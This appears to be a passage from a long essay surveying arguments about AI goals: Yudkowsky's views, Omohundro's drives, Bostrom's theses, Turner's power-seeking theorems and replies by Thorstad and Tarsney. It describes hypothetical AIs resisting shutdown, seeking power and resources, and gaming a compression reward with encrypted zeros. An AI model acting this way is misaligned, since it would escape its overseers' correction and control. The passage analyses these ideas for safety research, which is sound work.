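They suggest giving decisions to a "parliament" of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when a large share of its members agreed. In a toy test they imagine, engineers fine-tune three copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality. The engineers then show the models fabricated evidence that the origin of the belief that early death is bad undermines the reasons for holding it. The models are asked to vote on killing a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against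 would block the killing. The person does not exist, but the models are not told this.

Dale and Saad described this test but did not run it. Three copies of one model may also be more alike than their professed philosophies suggest, so the same argument could persuade all of them. Dale and Saad recommend varying the architecture and training data too, which should help. They acknowledge that a parliament that does nothing when in doubt would be unsuitable for driving on a motorway.

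Much of the danger they describe depends on an AI changing what it pursues because an argument persuades it that its values lack justification. That is a prediction about motivation, and people, at least, can keep a value after accepting that it is unjustified. For example, most philosophers who agree with Street presumably still love their children.

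## Early writing on superintelligence, 1996–2009

As a self-taught teenager in the 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind, including a machine, would question all its goals, drop the ones it could not justify, and do what was right. He later became one of the best-known people warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and much of his work began as criticism of his earlier view.

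### The case for building it anyway

Yudkowsky set out his reasoning on a transhumanist mailing list when he was seventeen. Following the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, he called superintelligences (AIs far more intelligent than any human) "Powers". The argument in Yudkowsky (1996), *Re: Singularity-worship*, goes roughly like this:

1. Most goals are subgoals. A man crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue so that his nose will stop itching. If he already has one in his hand, he has no reason to cross the room.
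2. These chains end in goals that evolution or upbringing supplied and that nobody has justified.
3. A mind that questioned *all* its goals would look for one that justified itself. Yudkowsky called this the Meaning of Life, and expected it to be the same for every observer.
4. Until it found that goal, the mind would adopt the interim goal of finding it.
5. So a Power would be ethical, provided that such a goal could override whatever its builders had put in.

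He opposed giving AIs built-in Laws of Robotics for the same reason, since the laws might get in the way. He thought the Powers would know if human lives had objective meaning. If human lives had none, he wrote, then ethically speaking he didn't care "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

He meant this. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post from September 1998, he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart, perhaps just for efficiency. He wanted to go ahead anyway, and said that his commitment hardly changed as the probabilities of the bad outcomes varied between 0% and 90%.

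This indifference to the odds came from an argument in decision theory. Let p be the probability that something matters objectively. If nothing matters, every outcome has a value of zero, so the expected advantage of building a superintelligence is

p × (advantage if something matters) + (1 − p) × 0.

In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky gave the hypothesis that life is meaningless a "moderate probability" but set it aside because it "cancels out". If life is meaningless, every choice has zero value, so only the possibility that life has meaning can affect a decision. People still disagreed about what that meaning was, so he thought the problem was probably too hard for humans and that they should build something able to solve it.

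The cancellation is valid, but Dan Fabulich pointed out a third possibility on the list in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), that goals have value only *to* particular agents. If an AI breaks Fabulich down for parts, the AI may call the outcome good and Fabulich may call it bad, and both may be right. This possibility doesn't cancel. Suppose there is a 30% chance that objective value exists and building the AI gains 10 units of it, a 50% chance that nothing matters, and a 20% chance that value is relative to agents and building the AI loses Fabulich 100 units. From his point of view, the expected advantage of building it is 3 + 0 − 20 = −17.

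Yudkowsky replied the same day that his design only needed the AI to assume that one option was "most correct", and that Fabulich could add the words "to the AI" if he liked. This reply explains how the AI would choose but gives Fabulich no reason to want the AI built.

Two months earlier, in *Re: Subjective Morality*, Yudkowsky had defined objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI", meaning a superintelligence. Moore's open question argument also counts against this definition.

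In the 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky still thought that "superintelligent" probably meant "super-ethical", but he no longer knew whether this would look anything like kindness. He also defended what he called the sovereignty of intelligence. He wrote that a Neanderthal could not have followed the argument people were having about morality, and that people at nearly every earlier point in history would have got it wrong. This is a fair reason to expect greater intelligence to help in answering moral questions, but it does not show that whoever finds the answer will act on it.

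### The premise he gave up

Yudkowsky reconstructed his old argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), partly from memory because he found his early writing too painful to reread. He used to tell critics who said a superintelligence would wipe out humanity that they were claiming either that this was the right thing to do, or that there was no right thing to do, in which case building one could not be wrong. This dilemma leaves out the possibility that wiping out humanity is wrong and the superintelligence does it anyway.

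He had missed this because he thought of "should" as whatever makes a mind act, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. By 2008 he could identify the unstated premise behind this view, that a logic able to compel any mind is what people mean by "right". The premise assumes both that such a logic exists, which is the motivational step, and that this logic is morality, which is the evaluative step. Even if the first assumption were true, the second would need an argument. If every possible mind could be argued into hoarding energy, for example, that would not make hoarding energy right.

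The young Yudkowsky knew the objection that an "ought" can only come from another "ought". He answered that, by the same reasoning, causes only come from other causes, and yet the world exists. He concluded that the answer lay beyond human concepts, perhaps in new physics, and saw this as another reason to build a superintelligence. But the analogy would show at most that some first "ought" exists, and a machine could know about it and still ignore it.

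A science fiction story he never finished led Yudkowsky to the concept of an optimization process, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a small region of what is possible. As he tells it in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he had been writing around 2002 about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites. His story added a physical effect that had no mind and did not evolve, but forced a certain outcome and whatever earlier events were needed to bring it about. Comparing the three, he saw that they all narrowed the future in this way.

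An artificial one, he now thought, needs a model that links possible actions to outcomes and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer towards a different future. Nothing in it pulls the ranking towards what is good. In 2001 he had recommended designing AIs to be friendly as a precaution, without being sure that an unfriendly superintelligence was possible. Now he concluded that his original design would certainly have killed everyone. As far as the design made sense at all, it would have filled the universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. (This is presumably what one gets from an AI that collects the means to discover a purpose and never finds one.)

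Describing an agent as a model plus a fixed utility function is a simplification, and people at least do not seem to work that way. They revise their goals after talking to each other, and a machine might too. But the direction of its revisions would depend on how it judged its goals, which is also part of its design.

Yudkowsky still cared about other kinds of mind after giving up the premise. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares write that they care about the welfare of all kinds of minds, including those that run on transistors. They object to rushing to build superintelligence because they expect it to kill the people now alive and ruin their hope for minds in general.

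### Stubborn minds, pebbles and boredom

Three essays from 2008 and 2009 set out what Yudkowsky believed instead. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (June 2008) starts from the fact that minds are physical systems. If one system hears an argument and then does X, it should be possible to specify another that hears the same argument and does Y. Yudkowsky also estimated that a claim about *all* minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less has about 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false.

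The main objection is that this works equally well against arithmetic. Some possible machine will hear a proof that there are infinitely many primes and print "no", but nobody doubts the proof on that account. A moral realist can say the same about a machine that is unmoved by a sound moral argument, and call it irrational. Yudkowsky accepted that some possible minds would reject ordinary reasoning from evidence too, and he did not think this made such reasoning optional. His argument is therefore not much use against moral realism. It does work against the expectation that *every* AI will come round in the end. It leaves open how many of the AIs that people are likely to build would do so, because a count of possible designs does not tell us which ones engineers will choose. (The orthogonality thesis later put the point in terms of goals and intelligence.)

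*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (August 2008) is Yudkowsky's parable about a species that cares only about making heaps of pebbles of the correct size. The correct sizes are the prime numbers, but the sorters have never worked out the rule, and they fight over large heaps. A heap of 91 can look correct until someone lays it out in seven rows of thirteen. Some sorters are confident that a sufficiently intelligent AI would build correct heaps, because building incorrect ones would be stupid. The reader can see that the AI might understand primes perfectly and have no interest in pebbles, and Yudkowsky meant readers to recognise their own reasoning about AI in the sorters' mistake.

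A moral realist will object that the story works only because everyone already agrees that heaps don't matter. If cruelty is bad regardless of human tastes, people are not in the sorters' position, and the parable can't show that they are. This objection seems right, but the parable still illustrates the difference between knowing a standard and caring about it.

Yudkowsky's own theory faces a further difficulty because it takes "right" to refer, roughly, to what human standards pick out, and the sorters' word to refer to primality. On this theory, a sorter who says "You ought to save the heap and let the child drown" does not contradict a human who says the opposite, because they are talking about different properties. Most people would think they disagree, much as in Horgan and Timmons's case of the other planet. Yudkowsky can reply that they disagree about what to do but not about any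 fact.

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future which does not inherit human values in detail will contain almost nothing of worth. His best example is an AI that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom. It might find the single best experience and replay it until the stars burn out. Another AI might value all the right activities but not consciousness, and fill the galaxies with discoveries that nobody enjoys making. Nick Bostrom had raised a related worry in 2004 about what competition might do to human evolution.

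*In Praise of Boredom*, which Yudkowsky had written earlier the same month, considers whether any intelligent agent would develop something like boredom because trying new things is useful. The usefulness of exploration doesn't imply that an agent will value novelty for its own sake. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, for example, does best by trying various machines until further trials are no longer worth their cost, and then playing the best one from then on. He explores only for information, so he stops when he has enough. A person who gets bored goes on wanting something new even when he knows that it will pay less.

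Critics of *Value is Fragile* usually object that values can be complicated without being fragile. A future without jokes would be worse, but hardly worthless. Yudkowsky allowed for this, since he claimed only that *some* single omissions would make the future nearly worthless. They would do so mostly because he imagined an AI that pushes whatever it does value to the extreme. If an AI stopped at "good enough", or imitated how people live, a missing value might do much less harm. The essay's argument is therefore strong for powerful maximizers but weaker for AI in general.

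### What the beetles did

Yudkowsky had already found a case in biology where scientists predicted the result of an optimization process by thinking of something they would have liked. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) describes biologists who believed, until the mid-1960s, that animals limit their breeding so that their group does not run out of food. They reasoned that groups that bred too much would starve and restrained groups would replace them. But within each group, the animals that breed freely leave more offspring than the restrained ones. Critics argued that selection between groups would seldom be strong enough to make up for this.

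Experimenters can make group selection as strong as they like in the laboratory. Michael Wade described the classic experiment in his 1976 paper *Group Selection Among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium*. He started each population of flour beetles with 16 adults, kept 48 populations in each treatment, and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next round from the largest populations, and in another from the smallest. In a control treatment every population founded one successor, so selection acted only within populations.

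*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. The controls had fallen from over 200 to about 50.

Yudkowsky reported that adult beetles in the small populations ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. A believer in restraint would have expected them to have fewer young and live in peace with plenty of flour. Goldsby and colleagues confirm that cannibalism was higher in these populations and explain why selection favoured it. A beetle that eats its neighbours' young gains an advantage over those neighbours and also lowers the count on which Wade was selecting. Laying fewer eggs would have lowered the count too, but the beetle would have lost out to others in its group.

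Wade's own account is more complicated than Yudkowsky's. He attributed the differences between treatments partly to cannibalism, but also to changes in fecundity, development time and body weight. If the beetles in the small populations were also laying fewer eggs, some of the decline was a kind of restraint, even though cannibalism contributed too.

Wade also selected populations for large size, and in these cannibalism was lower, even though it still benefited the individual. *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a defence of group selection by the biologist David Sloan Wilson published by ProSocial World, describes a similar experiment on hens. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, bred from the most productive hen in each cage, and egg production fell because these hens were the ones that suppressed the others' laying. Within six generations, the hens were plucking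 and killing each other. When he instead bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, the birds were peaceful and production rose by 160%.

Group selection produced something very like cooperation when the experimenter selected for eggs or surviving adults, and it produced cannibals when he selected for low numbers. Someone who knew only that selection was acting "for the good of the group" could not have predicted which result would follow.

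### Curiosity and the encrypted zeros

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit that led to a more exact version of the same dispute. He proposed that a good objective for an AI would be progress in compressing what it senses. Let h be everything the AI has observed so far, and L(h) the number of bits it needs to describe h. Whenever the AI finds a better way of describing the same observations, its reward is

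L_old(h) − L_new(h).

This objective is clever because it rules out two dull ways of scoring well. The AI gets no reward for pure noise, which can't be compressed, and almost none for a blank wall, which it can already describe in a few bits. It is rewarded for learning new patterns. For example, films of falling apples take fewer bits to store once the AI understands gravity. Schmidhuber thought the same drive would lead an AI to make art as well as do science.

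Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI could do better by building a box that picks a secret key, encrypts a long string of zeros, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key. Without the key, an encrypted string of a million zeros looks like noise, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it. With the key, it can store the string as "a million zeros, encrypted with *this*", which takes perhaps a thousand bits. The reward is the difference, about 999,000 bits, and the box can start again with a new key.

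Scientific discoveries would save the AI far fewer bits than the box does. A million bits of film contain a lot of flicker and grain that no law of physics will predict, so discovering gravity might save, say, 100,000 of them. If the AI never needs more bits to describe its data than the data contain, it can gain at most a million bits from a million bits of input. The box comes within about 0.1% of that limit, although nobody learns anything from it.

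Schmidhuber may still be right about the drive that makes people curious and lets them enjoy science, even if a machine that pursued the same drive without limit would end up with boxes of encrypted zeros. He was mistaken about what would satisfy that drive the most.

On the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky later used the exchange as an example of what he called an unforeseen maximum. A writer proposes an objective and asks which of the options that occur to him, in this case art, science, noise and blank walls, would score highest on it. The best of them is something he already admires, and he reports it as the optimum. But it is only the best option on his own list, and he tends to think of attractive options first. The biologists who expected restraint from animals made much the same mistake. The mistake is in line 1 of the argument from "optimal" to "good", and it makes the later steps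 look safer than they are, because an option chosen for being attractive will seem good.

A single higher-scoring option refutes a claim that something is optimal, but it does not establish what the optimum is. Yudkowsky's box yields more compression progress than science does, and something else may yield more than the box. An AI that could tamper with its own compressor might deliberately make it terrible, then collect the reward for repairing it. A real machine's choice among these would depend on how far it searches, and a weak one might never find anything that scores higher than the apples.

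## Instrumental convergence and what optimal behaviour shows, from 2008

Yudkowsky's box of encrypted zeros suggests that people are bad at guessing what an AI will do with a given objective. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that some of an AI's behaviour is predictable even to someone who doesn't know its objective. He presented the paper in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, and much of the later debate about what AI will want goes back to it.

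### The chess robot

The transcript of Omohundro's presentation, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), begins with a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play while it is switched off, so it will try to stay on. More computers would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire some, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them. Omohundro said the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its designers were very careful.

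The robot also has a reason to improve its software, because a better algorithm helps it in every later game. And it has a reason to protect its goal, because it will play less chess if somebody changes that goal to playing draughts. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let its rivals see this, so that they leave it alone.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduced the case for self-preservation to the remark that if you want to play good chess, and can't when you are off, you should try not to let anyone turn you off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, although some very smart adults did. The "should" is purely instrumental, so it does not follow that a robot's survival is worth anything.

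Ordinary chess programs don't try to stop people from unplugging them, because they choose only among legal moves. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research group at Utrecht University, similarly objected that such a program's goal means nothing outside the space it searches. That seems right about chess programs, but Omohundro was describing a far more capable system that predicts how its actions will affect the world. The objection does show that his argument depends on which options a system considers as well as on its objective.

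Whether an AI has the drives Omohundro described also depends on what its designers do. He used "drives" for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and in a talk he called some of them "positive and good" and others "quite disturbing".

### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned these ideas into a pair of claims:

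- *The orthogonality thesis.* More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom pictured the two as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".
- *The instrumental convergence thesis.* There are several instrumental values whose attainment would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which implies that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

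Bostrom's convergent values are surviving, keeping one's final goals, thinking better, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked calling these "drives". He pointed out that almost everyone who owes tax has reasons to file a return, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

Bostrom defined "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and the orthogonality thesis is plausible largely because of this definition. Even if moral truths exist, and anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may well be irrational and still plan as well as anyone.

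The thesis does not make an AI's goals unpredictable. Bostrom listed three ways to predict those goals or the resulting behaviour: competent designers may have given the AI a goal that we know about, engineers may have copied a human brain along with its motives, or the AI may have convergent instrumental reasons to act in certain ways. He added in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build. People who knew how to build the rest of a superintelligence might still find it hard to give it a goal that respects humans.

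Convergence has exceptions too. Omohundro had argued that a self-improving AI would remove all its inconsistencies, because others can exploit them. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles. Bostrom replied, about inconsistent beliefs, that an agent which doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or which never bets, loses little by having some. Even intelligence can cost more than it is worth. A sea squirt larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and digests part of its own brain. (Bostrom saw a resemblance to academics who get tenure.)

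An AI with a modest goal won't necessarily behave modestly. If its goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips, it can make them and then go on acquiring resources to check that there are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI will keep checking as long as no other action serves its goal better.

### Possible, buildable, likely

Someone who says that intelligence and goals are orthogonal might mean that highly intelligent agents with bizarre goals *could exist*, that people *could build* them, or that the AIs people build are *likely* to have such goals. These claims differ greatly in strength, and the fact that people could build such an agent doesn't make it likely that they will.

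In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong defended the possible version firmly and the buildable version more tentatively. He first excluded some goals for which the thesis is false. An agent whose main goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it.

For the possible version he used AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that does about as well as anything can on whatever reward signal it receives. AIXI can't exist, but we can imagine asking something like it to design an AI that can exist and has some goal G. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent agent could have goal G must say that this attempt would fail, and that a human society would also fail if it spent a million years and enormous resources on the task. This is very hard to believe for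 a goal like counting grains of sand.

Armstrong supported the buildable version by pointing out that human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers. If people can build a human-level AI, they can presumably build one with a goal that some human has had. He conceded that such arguments make the buildable version more likely but don't prove it.

Armstrong did not defend the version of the orthogonality thesis that concerns which goals are likely. He wrote that real developers would probably aim at "a narrow target in the space of goals", and that the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that intelligence will not give an AI good goals if they fail to. But he also wrote that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals, which is easy to misread as a statement about probabilities. The word "orthogonal" is easy to misread in the same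 way, because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". If every AI company tried to build kind AIs and succeeded, intelligence and kindness would be strongly correlated among AIs, and the thesis Armstrong defended would still be true.

### Shared means and shared values

Armstrong counted the ability to cooperate among the things that nearly any agent would find useful. He also cited Mark Waser, who had argued in 2008 that certain moralities are attractors that any AI will tend towards, given mild starting conditions. An argument combining the two ideas needs more than convergence. Even if intelligent AIs will cooperate because cooperation helps with almost any goal, the motivational step is still needed to conclude that they will come to value it.

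Bostrom described an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might treat people well for years because they help it get more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, he wrote, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Armstrong noted in a footnote that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once that no longer served its goals, and that an AI accumulating power would stop if it found a better way to reach them. Convergence is therefore no better evidence that an AI values power for its own sake than that it values peace for its own sake.

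Optimists could do better by starting from one of Bostrom's exceptions. Suppose other agents can inspect an AI's goals and won't trade with it unless they trust it. The AI then has a reason to make honouring its commitments a *final* goal and to let them verify the change. Here something really does go from useful to valued for its own sake. But this works only if the others can see what the AI's goals are, and people might not welcome the new value, since it covers commitments to fix prices too. (Nick Land's position, from 2013, was more radical: the convergent means are the only real ends there are.)

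### A depot and three towns

Pessimists have a more mathematical argument. Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork. The left road goes to a depot, where a worker switches the robot off permanently. The right road goes to a roundabout with exits to three towns, and the robot stays in whichever town it enters. There are four end states, one on the left and three on the right.

We know the map but not the reward function, which assigns a number to each state. So we draw the rewards for the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution (which rules out ties), and assume that the robot maximizes its average reward over an endless future. Rewards along the way then make no difference, and the optimal policy is to head for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal route goes to the depot with probability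 1/4 and through the roundabout with probability 3/4.

The argument also works without random draws, for any four different rewards. If the depot is worth 9 and the towns are worth 5, 2 and 1, the optimal robot turns left. But the same four numbers can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The 9 goes to the depot in 6 of these and to a town in the other 18, so turning right is optimal in three quarters of them.

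Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the proof, whenever the depot has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the first town's makes that town best. Each arrangement that favours the depot therefore has its own partner that favours the towns, so arrangements favouring the depot can't outnumber those favouring the towns.

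Models of this sort often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues concluded that in such models most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck with one "game over" screen, whereas a player who survives can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes.

They connected this to power by defining a state's power as roughly the reward an optimal agent could get from there on, averaged over the possible reward functions. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the depot has power 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the roundabout has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Turning right therefore "seeks power" in their sense.

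The definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the move to the state with more power is optimal for only a third of the reward functions drawn. Power averages how good the best outcome is across reward functions, so it can be higher after a move that is optimal less often.

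### What the count counts

The 3/4 is the share of reward functions for which turning right is optimal, not the chance that a trained robot will turn right. If its builders give a robot the goal of ending the day in the depot, and it pursues that goal well, it will turn left every time, however many other goals they might have given it. The share also depends on how much the robot values later rewards. If it cares only about its next step, and the roundabout's reward comes from the same distribution, the share drops from 3/4 to 1/2.

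The 3/4 is even less a measure of whether turning right is good, because a reward function that rewards the robot for flooding the first town counts exactly as much as one that rewards it for delivering medicine there.

Turner and colleagues said that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite models, though they expected the main conclusions to generalize. They also noted that designers usually try to specify a *good* reward function, so an arbitrary one is a poor guide to what designers will choose. But in the same discussion they wrote that "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Given the right kind of environment, this follows for most of the reward functions in the count, but predicting it of trained systems requires further premises about what training produces. A pessimist who omits those premises makes much the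 same mistake as an optimist who infers shared values from shared means.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objected to the counting itself. Suppose the company replaces the switched-off state with what he calls Dreamland, a network of harmless states where the robot counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine places to settle, nine of the twelve end states are now on the left, so by the same theorem turning *left* is optimal for three quarters of reward arrangements.

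If this shows what AIs would do, engineers can easily remove the danger by building a big enough Dreamland and telling their AIs about it. If it doesn't, presumably because any sensible agent would value the nine sheep-counting states about equally, then counting states was never a good guide to behaviour, and the original result about shutdown isn't one either.

A defender can answer that many realistic goals depend on the difference between two towns, while hardly any depend on the difference between two ways of counting sheep. This seems true, and it restores some of the worry about shutdown. But it relies on an assumption about which goals are realistic, and the theorem seemed not to need assumptions of that kind.

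Thorstad also doubted that we can learn much about the agents people might build by rearranging values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad nearly became that man. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more dangerous.

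Training doesn't shuffle an agent's values either, but it can give an agent the wrong ones, and Thorstad discussed some examples. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and when they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It had learned to pursue keys because collecting them had gone along with success during training.

### Reward and what training leaves behind

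Alex Turner, the first author of the power-seeking theorem, later argued that trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward. Suppose engineers train the delivery robot by rewarding it for scans. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and those may have been about doorsteps, parcels or the beep of the scanner. In training, every scan happens on a doorstep and makes a beep, so the engineers are selecting for doorsteps and beeps just as strongly as for scans. The reward alone doesn't determine which of these, if any, the robot will end up pursuing.

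*Two notions of a goal* examines Turner's claim by distinguishing an agent's *success metric* from its *target states*. The success metric is the measure by which training adjusts the agent, and the target states are what the agent aims at when it acts. If training stops at release, the metric no longer shapes the agent after that, but the agent may have targets for as long as it runs.

Replies to Turner have mostly concerned the scope of his claim. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to a discussion forum, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some systems learn to predict reward and then search for the plan with the highest prediction, and these can naturally be described as pursuing reward. Turner had mainly analysed a different family of methods, which strengthen successful behaviour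 directly. He has since conceded that he gave too little thought to language models, which are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. They could therefore start with thoughts about getting reward, which training could strengthen. He still doubts that ordinary training will produce a system that cares about its reward signal above all else.

Omohundro made a similar distinction in 2008. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of wins can raise the count without winning, but a robot whose goal is to win actual games gains nothing by doing so. He was thinking of goals that designers write down, though, and when training produces the goal, nobody writes down which of the two it will be.

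If Turner is right, a trained robot's behaviour need not be optimal for the reward function that trained it, so we can't predict what it will do directly from a theorem about optimal policies. But Bostrom's argument depends only on the AI having *some* lasting goal and planning well. A robot that has come to value the beep of a scanner, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't hear the beep while it is off.

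### Power by default

Three recent philosophical papers examine how much follows from that. Thorstad found a gap in the instrumental convergence thesis as Bostrom stated it. Bostrom starts from the claim that certain things would *help* agents reach a wide range of goals, and infers that many agents will *pursue* them. But agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

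He responded to the suggestion that training will go wrong badly enough to produce such AIs by arguing that language models understand a good deal of morality. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, what it would do as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such a system would not *misunderstand* the instruction as AIs do in older thought experiments. It is weak evidence about motivation, because a system can describe the right action when asked and still do something else when it acts.

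In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow accepted that some instrumental goals are convergent but denied that anyone had shown power to be one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argued that disempowering humans might not help with that, since it would leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with. He also warned that the thesis is true but uninteresting if power is defined as, for example, the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, which is obviously useful.

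In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) looked for a version of the instrumental convergence thesis that is both true and informative. He imagined an agent about whose goals we know almost nothing, so that any outcome is as likely as any other to be its favourite, and defined power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even take some risk to get it. An agent usually has more power by this definition if it survives, because it can still choose to do nothing.

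Most real choices aren't so clear-cut, because each option opens some doors and closes others. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank all options and also predict which ones such agents will tend to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three up, but four will do here. In position I, the agent can rule out one of the four, and the remaining three then have a probability of 1/3 each. In position II, it can raise one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. Now compare two agents:

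| Agent | Best expected value in position I | Best expected value in position II |
|---|---|---|
| Dreads one outcome (worth 0) and is happy with the rest (worth 1 each) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants one outcome (worth 1) and nothing else (worth 0 each) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please chooses position I, and the agent that is hard to please chooses position II. Predicting an agent's choice requires knowing which sort it is, because "more power" doesn't determine which position it will choose.

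The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as being able to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better, whatever the agent wants. So instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about an AI with a real chance of controlling everything, unless trying would badly set back its goals or it can expect to achieve them very well without trying. It predicts much less about an AI in a world full of other agents, like ours, where seeking power is risky and rules out some options, such as a quiet life.

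Even absolute power need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so meek that any of them would accept whatever another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without depriving the others of it. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. So whether an AI gains power at humanity's expense depends partly on what the AI wants, which neither the theorems nor the convergence thesis can establish.

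The remaining disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Governments have begun to base policy on the claim that AI will seek power with catastrophic results. Thorstad thinks that such a strong claim needs a strong argument, and that nobody has supplied one. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". He doesn't claim that the chance is that high, and he leaves open whether aligning such an agent will be hard. Thorstad's objections remove some reasons to expect an AI to seize power, but they don't give a reason to expect that it won't.

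## Whether a superintelligence would find and follow moral truth, from 2010

The young Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to do what was right because it would be clever enough to work out what that was. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a more careful version of this hope in an article about machines that design machines more intelligent than themselves. He contrasted Hume, who thought a perfectly rational being could value anything, with Immanuel Kant, who thought a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and greater intelligence brings greater rationality, then an explosion of intelligence would bring an explosion of morality.

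Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. He pointed out that Kant's kind of rationality might already include morality, in which case a machine could become far more intelligent without becoming more rational in that sense. If Kant was right, he added, designers would find it harder to set the values of later systems, because a sufficiently intelligent one might reject its predecessors' values as irrational.

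### The argument and a missing premise

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. *(Moral realism.)*
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Any agent that knows a moral truth is moved to act on it, strongly enough to outweigh its other goals. *(A strong form of moral internalism.)*
4. So a superintelligence would act morally.

People who find this reassuring usually go on to conclude that humans would be safe. That takes a further premise, which they seldom state:

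5. What is morally right is also good for humans.

The argument for line 4 starts from what is true, so it doesn't require the evaluative step of claiming that cooperation or intelligence is good because it scores well on something. If there are moral truths, an agent that acts on them is acting well. The argument still requires its own version of the motivational step, from what the AI knows to what it wants.

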